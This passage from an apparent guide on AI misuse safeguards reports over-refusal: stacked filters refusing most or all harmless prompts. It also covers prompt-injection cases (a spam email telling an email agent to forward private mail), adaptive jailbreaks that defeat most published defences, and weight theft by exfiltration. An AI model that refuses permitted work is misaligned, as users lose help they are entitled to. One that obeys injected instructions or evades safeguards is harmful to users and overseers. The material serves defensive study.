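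Both companies also restrict resale to keep unvetted people from reaching the unlocked models. OpenAI prohibits participants from passing Daybreak access to their customers. Anthropic separately approves security firms whose staff use Claude for a client, provided the client gets only finished work that staff have reviewed. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

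Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a set of protections first applied to Claude Opus 4, includes a test for such exemptions. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that before the company shares a version with reduced safeguards, it has to show that other controls give an equivalent level of assurance. Vetting, secure access, monitoring, logs and an incident plan could together be enough to compensate for the missing classifier.

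Vetting has weaknesses of its own:

- Many of the security requirements rely on the applicant's word. Anthropic asks an organisation to attest that it uses multi-factor login, for example, and a false statement might go unnoticed until something went wrong.
- A vetted account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. This is a good reason for hardware keys and short-lived credentials. If an API key lasts seven days and leaks at a random moment, the thief can use it for three and a half days on average.
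- The checks can malfunction. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to apply again.

Selective access also raises a question of fairness. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that it lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. OpenAI says it doesn't want to decide centrally who may defend themselves, and prefers objective criteria that it can apply automatically. Objective criteria still favour established firms. A small testing company without a recognised accreditation can join Anthropic's Red Team tier only if it has been registered for a year, has at least two certified testers and provides other evidence. Anthropic aims to decide those applications in two weeks but says high demand is slowing reviews. The wait could seriously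 delay someone responding to an attack.

The example provider can't run five tiers, but it might manage one for biologists. If 2,000 of them apply and each application takes half an hour, one person would need 1,000 hours, or about half a working year, to process them all. The tier could remove most of the biologists' false flags from the review queue. The provider should keep logging their queries and be able to switch the ordinary filter back on for any account, as Anthropic can for organisations it exempts.

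### The Rule of Two for agents

Vetting users doesn't stop prompt injection, because the user is the victim. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes limiting the agent instead, until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse injected instructions. The rule draws on a similarly named policy for Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser, and on the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's name for a dangerous combination of agent abilities. It concerns three properties:

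- A: the agent can process untrustworthy input, such as mail from strangers or web pages.
- B: the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent may have at most two of these properties in one session. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context window, a person has to approve what the agent does, or the designer has to provide another reliable check.

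Meta's main example is an email assistant much like the accountant's. An attacker sends her a spam message containing hidden instructions to collect her private mail and forward it. The attack needs the agent to read the spam (A), have access to the inbox (B) and be able to send mail (C). Removing any one of these breaks the chain, but the three designs that result differ a great deal in usefulness:

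| Properties kept | How the assistant works | What the accountant loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads only mail from senders she trusts | Help with mail from new clients | An attacker takes over a trusted sender's account |
| A and C | It never sees her real inbox or other private data | Almost everything she wanted it for | An attacker uses it to send spam |
| A and B | It writes to trusted recipients only, or waits for her to approve each draft | Time spent approving drafts | She approves a bad draft without reading it |

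For most email users, keeping A and B is probably best, because the assistant can still read everything and write drafts. Keeping A and C makes more sense for Meta's research assistant, which can visit any website. It runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without the user's logins and with little private information beyond the prompt. For a coding agent that works inside a company, Meta keeps B and C and filters the agent's data sources by author.

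Designers can easily overlook some forms of communication. For example, requesting a web page also sends information, because the address can contain private data. Meta's travel assistant, which keeps A and B, may therefore visit only addresses that trusted sources have returned, not ones it makes up. It also asks the user to confirm every booking and payment.

An agent can sometimes move from one pair of properties to another. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens the company's internal files. The switch has to be one-way, since hidden instructions from the web may still be in the agent's context. They can do much less damage if the agent can no longer send anything out.

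The example provider's agent has all three properties. The provider could split it into a research mode without customer data and an office mode that needs approval to send anything. Customers who bought the agent to work overnight would dislike this. Meta also expects problems with background tasks, where asking for human approval is disruptive or doesn't work.

### Criticism of the rule

A diagram of the rule labels every combination of two properties "Safe" and the combination of all three "Danger", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). The "Safe" label overstates the protection. An agent with A and C but no private data can still send spam or damage whatever it can change. An agent with A and B can't send the accountant's invoices anywhere, but it could tell her that a fraudulent invoice is genuine, and she might pay it. Meta is more careful in its text, where it says that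 the rule is no substitute for giving an agent as few permissions as possible. Meta also says that the rule doesn't cover false information in an agent's answers, which it treats as a less serious outcome, though in an accounts department that could be the more expensive one.

The B and C design also requires someone to decide which sources are trustworthy, which brings back some of the uncertainty the rule is supposed to avoid. A company's own document store may not count as trustworthy if outsiders can add to it. According to Straiker, which sells security for agents, researchers redirected an agent over 90 per cent of the time by hiding five malicious instructions in a database of millions of documents.

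Evoke Security (2025), another vendor, calls the rule a good start but insufficient. It objects that human approval moves the burden to users, which it says is known to fail. Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning blindly. If the accountant's assistant asks for approval 40 times a day, she approves 10,000 actions in 250 working days. Perhaps one of them is hostile, and she is unlikely to read that one carefully.

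Fewer and clearer approval requests should help. If 38 of the 40 daily messages go to people she already writes to, the assistant could send those without asking and request approval only for the other two, showing her the recipient and the attachments. That leaves 500 approvals a year, which she is more likely to read. However, an injection could then make the assistant send something embarrassing to an existing client without her seeing it.

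### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A provider can restrict an agent to a list of permitted sites. The provider should enforce the list in the network or the tool, because injected text might override a rule that exists only in the agent's instructions. The list protects less if it includes sites where anyone can post, such as code repositories or shared documents, since an attacker could leave instructions or collect data there. Shorter lists are safer but cause more failed tasks, and the number of sites an agent needs may range from three for filing expenses to hundreds for booking travel.

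Some products offer a restricted mode for people at particular risk. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT disables or restricts tools that an attacker could use to extract data. For example, it limits browsing to cached pages, so the model makes no live requests to outside sites. An optional mode reduces usefulness only for the people who choose it, but protects only them. For the example provider, such a mode might be the quickest agent restriction to ship, since removing tools takes less work than building new checks. The provider could make it the default for new business customers and let their administrators turn on one tool at a time.

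An agent's permissions need to specify which actions it may take in a system. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent in without establishing this. For example, an agent that pays suppliers could be allowed only to pay existing suppliers, up to $200 a day. A determined attacker might eventually succeed with prompt injection even if a better filter cut the success rate tenfold, but the payment limit would cap the gain at $200 a day, and only an existing supplier could collect it.

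The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that designers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, and advises them to limit its impact. Microsoft, quoted by Straiker, similarly advises reducing the harm that an agent can do "even when successfully manipulated". Making actions easy to reverse also limits harm. An agent that moves files to a recycling bin can do less lasting damage than one that deletes them, and a payment delayed by an hour can be cancelled during that time.

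### Capping outbound data

The same approach works unusually well against the theft of model weights, because large models' weights take up so much space. Copying S gigabytes of weights over the network takes at least S/R days if the servers that hold them can send out only R gigabytes a day. At 20 gigabytes a day, copying 2 terabytes takes 100 days, whereas an uncapped 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send the same amount in about 27 minutes.

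A thief can compress the weights before transferring them. Fourfold compression leaves 500 gigabytes, which takes 25 days to transfer, and the copy may still be usable even if it loses some accuracy. The provider should therefore base the cap on the size of the smallest useful copy.

A slower theft gives the provider more chances to notice it. If security staff have an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing the theft each day, they have a 99.4 per cent chance of catching it over 100 days, but only a 72 per cent chance over 25. These figures assume that someone is monitoring the transfers, since a cap without monitoring only slows the theft.

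The cap can't be lower than the output customers need. If the example provider's answers average 2 kilobytes each, or about 350 words, 10 million answers a day total 20 gigabytes. A cap of 25 gigabytes would leave 5 for a thief, who would need 400 days to take the full weights or 100 to take the compressed copy. Going faster would mean displacing customers' answers, which customers would notice. If one answer in 20 included a 200-kilobyte image, the daily output would grow to 120 gigabytes. A thief who could hide in all of that traffic would need 17 days, or about four with compression.

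Caps also protect small models poorly. At 20 gigabytes a day, a thief can take a 40-gigabyte model in two days. The cap has to cover all the servers together, because if 50 servers hold the weights and each has its own daily allowance of 20 gigabytes, a thief who controls all of them can take 2 terabytes in two days.

In May 2025, Anthropic included "preliminary" caps on outbound data among more than 100 security controls for Claude Opus 4. It described the caps as more experimental than the other controls, many of which follow established practice. Anthropic expects to lower the caps over time until even an attacker who has taken over much of its systems would find it very difficult to steal the model's weights before anyone notices. Setting the caps required staff to find out what data was leaving and why, which has already improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks.

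Capping the traffic that leaves an AI data centre's servers reduces the amount of data to inspect. This is useful because monitoring techniques that work in office networks may be infeasible at the data volumes AI requires, as the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, warns.

The caps don't stop someone from physically removing a disk or distilling the model through ordinary answers. Anthropic combined them with a rule that any employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get time-limited approval from a second person. The example provider could adopt a version of this rule in weeks. Two-person approval is inconvenient in a small company, where the second person may be asleep when a server fails, so the rule needs an emergency procedure that leaves a record.

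### Security levels and work that has to start early

How low the cap should be, and what else the provider needs, depends on who might try to steal the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals who attack opportunistically, and level 3 criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 those agencies' top-priority operations.

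Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and insiders without access to the systems that process the weights. They aren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. This roughly matches RAND's level 3, minus the most dangerous insiders that level covers. A company with a valuable model can't assume that the excluded groups will leave it alone.

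Standards for the higher levels are still at an early stage. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, scheduled workshop talks on a RAND standard for level 3 and a proposed standard for level 5. It has also published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which covers threats and security gaps. In the meantime, the Foundation for American Innovation recommends adapting a proven general baseline, which is realistic for a small provider.

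The level 5 proposal shows how much a provider can't add at the last minute. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, and says that providers can't retrofit them on short notice:

- **Buildings.** The facilities need controlled entrances and shielding against signals that equipment gives off. Adding these to a finished data centre could mean rebuilding much of it.
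- **Chips.** The processors that run the model should protect its weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Current commercial chips don't fully do this. New hardware features take years to develop, so a buyer has to influence the design early.
- **Staff.** The organisation needs a long-running system for vetting and monitoring the people with access. Private companies may be unable to vet them well enough without government help.

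The draft also calls for hardware, rather than an ordinary software setting, to enforce the cap on outbound data, so that the cap holds even if every other defence fails and nobody detects the theft. Thiergart and colleagues would put the weights in isolated "enclaves", each in a single building, and require staff to carry larger transfers on encrypted disks. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. They say the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and they call for other controls where it isn't. To reduce the output, a company can discard the model's reasoning before sending the answer, or combine results inside the enclave.

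A level 5 network has no connection to outside networks. It suits a laboratory that uses its most capable model for its own research, but the example provider couldn't use one to sell 10 million answers a day. The provider could still apply the cheaper parts now, by capping outbound data, requiring two people to approve access to the weights and deleting unused copies. The expensive parts depend on decisions it may be about to make anyway. Signing a ten-year lease on an unsuitable building, or ordering its next chips without asking about their security features, may rule out strong protection for a model it hasn't yet trained.

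## Combining several weak safeguards

The example provider can afford filters, account limits, tool restrictions and data caps, but none is strong enough alone, so it will probably run several at once. The earlier estimate that 2.7 to 30 per cent of attacks would get through three such layers is too wide to base a decision on. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that everyone recommends layers "and nobody says what a layer is worth". The calculation is short, but its inputs are hard to measure.

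### What another layer adds

Suppose that a topic filter and a guard classifier both read every prompt. The filter misses a share p₁ of attacks and the classifier misses a share p₂. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and positive if the two tend to miss the same attacks. The share of attacks that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The product p₁p₂ is the share of inputs that would get through both layers if their misses were independent, and the rest of the formula corrects for correlated misses. The formula is exact for any two layers that see the same input and either catch it or miss it.

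Suppose the filter and the classifier each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), 1 per cent of attacks get through both. If ρ is 0.5, the correlation adds 0.5 × 0.09, or 4.5 percentage points, so 5.5 per cent get through. The classifier still stops 45 per cent of the attacks that the filter misses, but a provider that assumed independence would expect it to stop 90 per cent.

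| Correlation ρ | Attacks that both layers miss | Share of the filter's misses that the classifier catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A low ρ can be misleading when one layer is much better than the other, because ρ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. If the classifier misses 2 per cent of attacks and the filter misses 30 per cent, the highest possible ρ is about 0.22. At that value, the filter adds nothing, because it misses every attack that the classifier misses.

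*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) expresses the same loss as a number of layers. If P is the share of attacks that every layer misses and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, the stack is equivalent to ln P / ln g independent layers. Two layers that each miss 10 per cent of attacks, with ρ at 0.5, are equivalent to ln 0.055 / ln 0.1, or about 1.26, independent layers.

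### What several layers cost harmless users

If any layer can block a query, false positives accumulate. Three layers that each independently block 2 per cent of harmless queries together block 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 per cent. For the example provider, that is 588,000 harmless queries a day, compared with 200,000 for one layer.

Fewer harmless queries are blocked overall when the layers' errors on them are correlated. If all three layers blocked the same harmless queries, the total would stay at 2 per cent. The provider would therefore like layers that miss different attacks but wrongly block the same harmless queries. Such layers may be hard to find, since layers that judge queries differently will probably differ on both attacks and harmless queries.

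The provider could instead block a query only when at least two of the three layers flag it. If the layers' errors are independent, this would block 0.12 per cent of harmless queries. But if each layer misses 10 per cent of attacks, 2.8 per cent would get through, compared with 0.1 per cent when any one layer can block. Requiring two flags makes sense when each layer has too many false positives to block queries on its own.

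### How often real layers fail together

Yang collected 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. The layers of safeguards were a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of the action, and language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the dangerous actions, and 5.2 per cent were missed by both. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed only 1.1 per cent. This implies a ρ of about 0.43, close to the 0.5 in the example.

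The rules alone missed 13.4 per cent and one judge alone missed 10.5 per cent, but together they missed only 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their misses were independent. By Yang's measure, two judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, and the rules plus one judge were worth between 1.8 and 2.1.

Using judges from different companies hardly helped. A judge from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek together gave the equivalent of less than 1.4 layers of protection. A second guard model bought from another company may therefore make many of the same mistakes as the first.

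Nobody tried to beat these layers in the tests, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rules also missed 53 per cent of the dangerous actions in a cloud computing set they weren't written for. On another team's collection of risky commands, every layer missed most cases, and the rules' and judges' misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Yang detected no correlation between the rules' and judges' misses in the main data, but had too few joint misses to establish independence.

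Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 15 defences against chatbot jailbreaks. Among the guard models that checked answers, the best one reduced attack success by 70.8 per cent on average, the best pair by 83.7 per cent, and all four together by 87.6 per cent, so the last two added little. If the pair's misses had been independent, the reduction would have been about 90 per cent. That comparison is rough because the figures average over five attacks and allow several tries at each request.

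The evidence is mixed on whether layers work better when some check prompts and others check answers. Two filters on prompts and two on answers reduced attack success by 94.6 per cent. This was a larger reduction than four filters on answers achieved, but smaller than the 95.4 per cent from four on prompts. Which filters were used seems to have mattered at least as much as where they were placed.

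Larger combinations also refused more harmless prompts. Luo and Han tested their recommended stacks on two newer models, using 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The two larger stacks rejected 7 to 8 per cent of these prompts, while a pair of small prompt filters rejected 1.2 per cent and still reduced attack success by 85 to 90 per cent. The attacks weren't adapted to any of the stacks, so a provider would probably see smaller reductions against a determined attacker.

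### Seven safeguards, alone and together

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna, a small older model that is easy to jailbreak, and repeated most of the work on a version of Llama 2 that refuses far more readily. The attackers knew which safeguard they faced and adapted to it. The safeguards were a guard classifier, two probes that read different depths of the model, two filters for unusual text, a safety reminder in the system prompt, and a perturbation method, which gives the model several slightly scrambled copies of a prompt and goes with the majority of the responses.

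Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people confuse three quantities when they ask whether safeguards fail together:

| Quantity | How to measure it | What it tells the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Attack each safeguard separately, with prompts tailored to it | Whether attackers can get the same harmful requests past each safeguard |
| Shared misses | Give both safeguards exactly the same prompts | Whether they miss the same inputs, which is the ρ in the formula |
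| Success against the whole stack | Attack the assembled system | What the provider actually faces |

Shared vulnerabilities, shared misses, and attack success against the whole stack are different measures, and none can substitute for another. Two safeguards share a vulnerability if attackers can get the same request past each of them, and they share a miss if the same prompt gets past both. For example, a text filter and a guard classifier might both be vulnerable to a request about poison, while each would catch the prompts that get past the other. Neither shared vulnerabilities nor shared misses predict success against the whole stack, because an attacker needs one prompt that gets past every safeguard, and some safeguards change the text that later ones see.

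The team tried 100 harmful requests three times against each safeguard. The main attack tested a median of 720 candidate prompts per request. The other worked differently and tested only 24. Each cell below gives a share between 0 and 1, for Vicuna:

| Safeguard | Success of the main attack | Success of the smaller attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
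| Guard classifier | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Perturbation method | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Safety reminder | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Probe, middle of the model | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Probe, early in the model | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Unusual-text filter, by likelihood | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Unusual-text filter, by token patterns | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

Against the main attack, the guard classifier was by far the best safeguard, the perturbation method helped a little, and the other five made no clear difference. The smaller attack made a thirtieth as many tries but got through the guard classifier more than six times as often. Its success rate was 0.19 with the guard classifier, barely below the 0.22 for the unprotected model. The safety reminder, which had made no clear difference against the main attack, reduced the smaller attack's success rate to 0.07. A provider that had tested only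 the main attack might have removed the reminder and relied on the guard classifier.

An automated grader decided which attacks succeeded. A person rechecked a sample of the hardest cases and counted more successes, so the true success rates may be somewhat higher. The grader's errors are too small to explain the guard classifier's drop from 0.74 to 0.03, but they make small differences between the other safeguards unreliable.

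### The correlation with no safeguards at all

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared which requests got past each safeguard under the main attack, and most pairs of safeguards appeared strongly correlated. Excluding pairs with the guard classifier, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. This does not necessarily mean that the safeguards share a blind spot.

To check this, they ran the same attack three times against the unprotected model and compared the runs. The successes had an average correlation of 0.62. No safeguard was present, so this correlation must come from other factors, mainly that some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. The most correlated pair of safeguards was 0.026 above this average, while the three estimates behind the average differed by up to 0.094. So the study found no pair of safeguards whose failures were clearly more correlated than the successes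 of two attacks on the unprotected model. When the team controlled for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation between safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

Alotaibi and Ahmed claim only that their experiment can't attribute the correlation, which is near 0.62, to the safeguards' mechanisms. They don't claim that the safeguards are independent, since that correlation is far from zero. They had expected safeguards to fail together because all of them surround the same model, but their results neither establish nor rule out that explanation. The study also doesn't cover large current models, long conversations or prompt injection.

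A provider shouldn't put 0.62 into the formula for joint failure either, because it measures whether attackers succeed with the same requests using different prompts, and the formula requires the correlation on identical prompts. When both were tested on the same 800 prompts from the main attack, one probe and one unusual-text filter had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 prompts. These correlations mostly show that four of the seven safeguards blocked almost nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend running the unprotected model on the same prompts, which makes an inactive safeguard easy to recognise.

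### The whole stack

With all seven safeguards in place on Vicuna, the main attack succeeded 7 times in 300, compared with 9 times against the guard classifier alone. This difference is too small to mean anything. The guard classifier stopped so many attempts that the experiment couldn't show whether the other six safeguards helped, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested those six without it.

Together, the remaining six safeguards let through 57% of attacks. Counting only the requests that got past all six when each was used alone would have predicted 47%. The combination still did better than its strongest safeguard, which let through 65%, but by less than half the predicted margin. Four pairs of safeguards did no better than the stronger of the two alone.

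The prediction for harmless users was also too optimistic. Of 100 harmless prompts, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested alone, so a provider would predict a false refusal rate of 0.60 for the stack. The measured rate was 0.83, and the stack refused 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused by itself. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these extra refusals to interactions, because the safety reminder and the perturbation method change what the model and the other safeguards receive. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398.

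On Llama 2, the attack never got through all seven safeguards in 300 attempts, but the stack also refused every harmless prompt. The model refused half of the first 100 harmless prompts without any safeguards, so much of this over-refusal came from the model itself. Without the guard classifier, the attack succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with a predicted 1.3%. The predicted attack success rates were therefore too low on both models whenever the test was sensitive enough to check them.

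Attacks designed for layered systems can succeed much more often than standard ones. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) describe such an attack in *STACK*. It succeeded on 71 per cent of clearly harmful requests against a layered pipeline that had stopped every attempt by a standard attack.

FAR.AI's leaderboard offers more encouraging, though indirect, evidence for layers. Fable 5, one of the two models that held up, has classifiers as well as refusal training, and McKenzie and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI used layered pipelines on the earlier Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. But FAR.AI compared whole products, so its results can't show how much the number of layers contributed. xAI had also added topic filters to refusal training in earlier Grok models, which suggests that having more than one layer isn't enough. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a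 defence already exists for every weakness the search found, so the weaker models may have lacked the right layers.

### Choosing layers that observe different things

The example provider should have each layer check something different. A guard classifier could read the prompt, a permission rule could check where the agent sends mail, and an account monitor could count flags over several weeks. Someone who disguises a request well enough to fool the classifier still has to send the accountant's invoices to an address the permission rule allows.

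Researchers have partly tested this rule. Yang's results support it for text rules and language-model judges, but Yang's tests didn't include an adaptive attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed did include one, but couldn't tell whether any pair of mechanisms was more alike than another. None of these studies tested the provider's exact combination, so the case for it rests mostly on reasoning. Other industries use the same reasoning. Nuclear plants, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* notes, combine reliable equipment with surveillance and emergency plans, and these protections do quite different jobs.

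Each layer also has to work well enough on its own. A rule that matches only known bad addresses may be independent of the classifier but will still miss most new ones. Yang's text rules missed over half of the dangerous cloud actions, so a judge paired with them had to catch those actions by itself.

### Revealing little about which layer blocked

An attacker who knows which layer blocked a prompt can attack that layer alone. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making refusals look alike, whether they come from the model or a classifier. The example provider could show every blocked user the same message with a reference number. Support staff could use the number to look up what happened and help honest users who complain.

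There is suggestive evidence that hiding which layer blocked an attack helps. A version of McKenzie and colleagues' attack that didn't need this information succeeded 33 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the version that did. The two versions also differed in other ways, so the gap is only a rough measure of the value of secrecy. A 33 per cent success rate is also far too high for a provider to treat secrecy as a strong safeguard.

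Response times can also reveal which layer blocked a prompt, so McKenzie and colleagues suggest running every layer even after an early one blocks the prompt. This usually wastes little money, even for a provider that puts cheap checks first to save on later ones.

### Putting cheap checks first

Suppose a topic filter costs 1 unit per query, a guard classifier costs 50, and each blocks 1 per cent of traffic. Running the filter first costs an average of 1 + 0.99 × 50, or 50.5 units per query. Running the classifier first costs 50 + 0.99 × 1, or about 51. Putting the filter first saves only about 1 per cent, because nearly all queries are harmless and go through both layers anyway. Also running the classifier on queries the filter has blocked would use up that saving, a small expense for hiding which layer blocked them.

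By simple arithmetic, running the cheap checks first saves money. The saving is much larger in a cascade like Anthropic's, where most queries skip the expensive check, but attacks that the cheap check misses skip it too. It is less clear whether the order affects security. Alotaibi and Ahmed put the cheap text filters before the guard classifier, and both before the safeguards that change the model's output. They tested only this order and warn that the results may not apply to a different one. It seems sensible to put filters before any layer that rewrites the prompt, so that they check the user's original text, but this too is reasoned rather than tested. A provider that changes the order should test the stack again.

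### Removing layers that add only false refusals

A layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to whether it should stay. Yang added a pack of cloud rules that reduced the text rules' miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, but the pack caught nothing that a combination of three judges and the original rules had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns, which on its own missed 86 per cent of dangerous actions, still caught two or three that any given three of the judges missed.

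The provider should therefore run the whole stack with and without the layer, on the same attacks and harmless queries, and count the extra attacks the layer stops and the extra harmless queries it blocks. It should leave out attacks that would have failed anyway. On Llama 2, one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but hardly any of those prompts would have worked on the unprotected model.

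Assume as before that the provider gets 1,000 harmful queries a day, each doing 5,000 times as much harm as an ordinary query does good. If the filter and classifier each miss 10 per cent of these and their misses are independent, adding the classifier would stop 90 more harmful queries a day and avoid 450,000 units of harm. With ρ at 0.5, it would stop 45 more and avoid 225,000 units. If the classifier also blocked 2 per cent of the harmless queries that the filter had let through, honest users would lose about 196,000 units of benefit, leaving little net benefit to justify the expense of running it. If half of the blocked attackers also got the same help elsewhere, the classifier would avoid only about 112,000 units of harm, less than the benefit lost, and the provider should remove it or raise its blocking threshold.

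Alotaibi and Ahmed's results seem to favour removing most of their full stack, but only for one kind of attack. Against that kind, adding the other six safeguards to the guard classifier stopped two more attacks in 300 and raised false refusals on the matched harmless prompts from 26 to 83 per cent. The safety reminder, one of those six, was the best single safeguard against the other kind of attack. The rule to remove useless layers therefore has good experimental support only for a layer that has proved useless against several different attacks.

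If a layer refers cases to a person, the provider should also check that someone will be available to review them. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4 per cent of dangerous actions if referrals to a human counted as catches, and 9.8 per cent if they didn't. If the example provider has nobody to read referrals overnight, it should use the higher figure for those hours or have the agent wait until morning.

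When a provider stops using a layer to block queries, it can keep the layer running in logging mode if that is cheap. The provider would then see whether the layer starts flagging confirmed misuse that the other layers miss, and could switch blocking back on without rebuilding the layer.

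## Testing safeguards against people who adapt

Most of the calculations so far depend on a detection rate or a miss rate that the example provider has to measure itself. The quickest way is to run a few hundred known attacks and count how many get through. But people wrote those attacks to beat other systems. Someone who wants a harmful result from this one will look at the refusal, change something and try again.

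### Twelve defences and an attacker who learns

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used adaptive attacks, usually run by a program that revised its attempts based on the system's responses. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. Under the adaptive attacks, it rose above 90 per cent for most of them.

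The table covers the eight defences the team tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks for agents. The fixed attack is a standard one from the benchmark. All the rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro except the last, because MetaSecAlign is itself a model.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
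| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filters inputs | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | Filters inputs | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Filters inputs | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Reruns the task without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |
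| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 5% | 96% | 73% |

The MetaSecAlign paper had reported an attack success rate of 2 per cent. On other benchmarks, adaptive attacks succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO, an automatically optimised safety prompt, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which train the model on known attacks. Data Sentinel plants a hidden test to detect injected instructions. Its paper had reported almost no missed attacks, but the team got past it in every case.

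The results for a smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, show how a fixed test can mislead. The fixed attack never worked on it, with or without a defence, so a provider that used only this test could have concluded that any of the defences worked perfectly. The adaptive attack succeeded 75 per cent of the time without a defence and between 47 and 81 per cent of the time with a defence.

People did even better than the program. More than 500 took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the participants succeeded in all 29 and the program in 69 per cent. This comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as beaten if any participant beat it, while the program had a single run. Among the individuals who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75 per cent.

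Few of the participants' submissions worked, however. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 per cent succeeded against MELON, compared with 11.1 per cent without it. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The attackers had advantages that a real one might lack. They had plenty of computing power, and the program had access to a filter's confidence in its decision. Details of how a defence worked also helped. Against MELON on another model, the program succeeded 76 per cent of the time without them and 95 per cent with them. But the program didn't need many queries. In the scenarios where it succeeded, the median number before its first success was 13 with no defence and at most 46 for any defence in the table.

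None of the 12 defences bans anyone, but other controls could catch an attacker who needs 46 tries. If the attacker had to practise on the example provider's own service, a monitor that flagged 5 per cent of the tries would catch them about 91 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues also left out agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text, because the attack would fail by design in most scenarios. Such agents can do fewer kinds of task, but the reason for leaving them out suggests that restrictions hold up better than filters. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may be most of the people a cheap filter has to stop.

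Newer systems show a similar gap between ordinary and adversarial tests. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that none kept its ordinary safety rating under jailbreak attack.

### A test procedure

AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five steps for a developer. It states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to keep checking after release, and argues that all this is enough. The example provider could turn these principles into the following routine:

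1. Write down what the safeguards must prevent, by whom and for how long. For example: "Until 30 June, someone with no biology training and less than $30,000 must need at least 200 hours to get usable answers to half of our 40 questions about biological weapons." A system can fail that requirement, whereas "our safeguards are robust" is too vague to test. Experts on the threat should write the questions.
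2. List the deployed configurations and test each one. The chat app, the API and the biologists' tier may run the same model with different filters and thresholds, so a good result for one doesn't carry over to the others.
3. Attack each layer alone, then the whole stack. Tests of single layers help staff decide what to repair, but they don't predict how the assembled system will do.
4. Measure harmless refusals with the same settings. Otherwise a team can pass the third step by blocking nearly everything.
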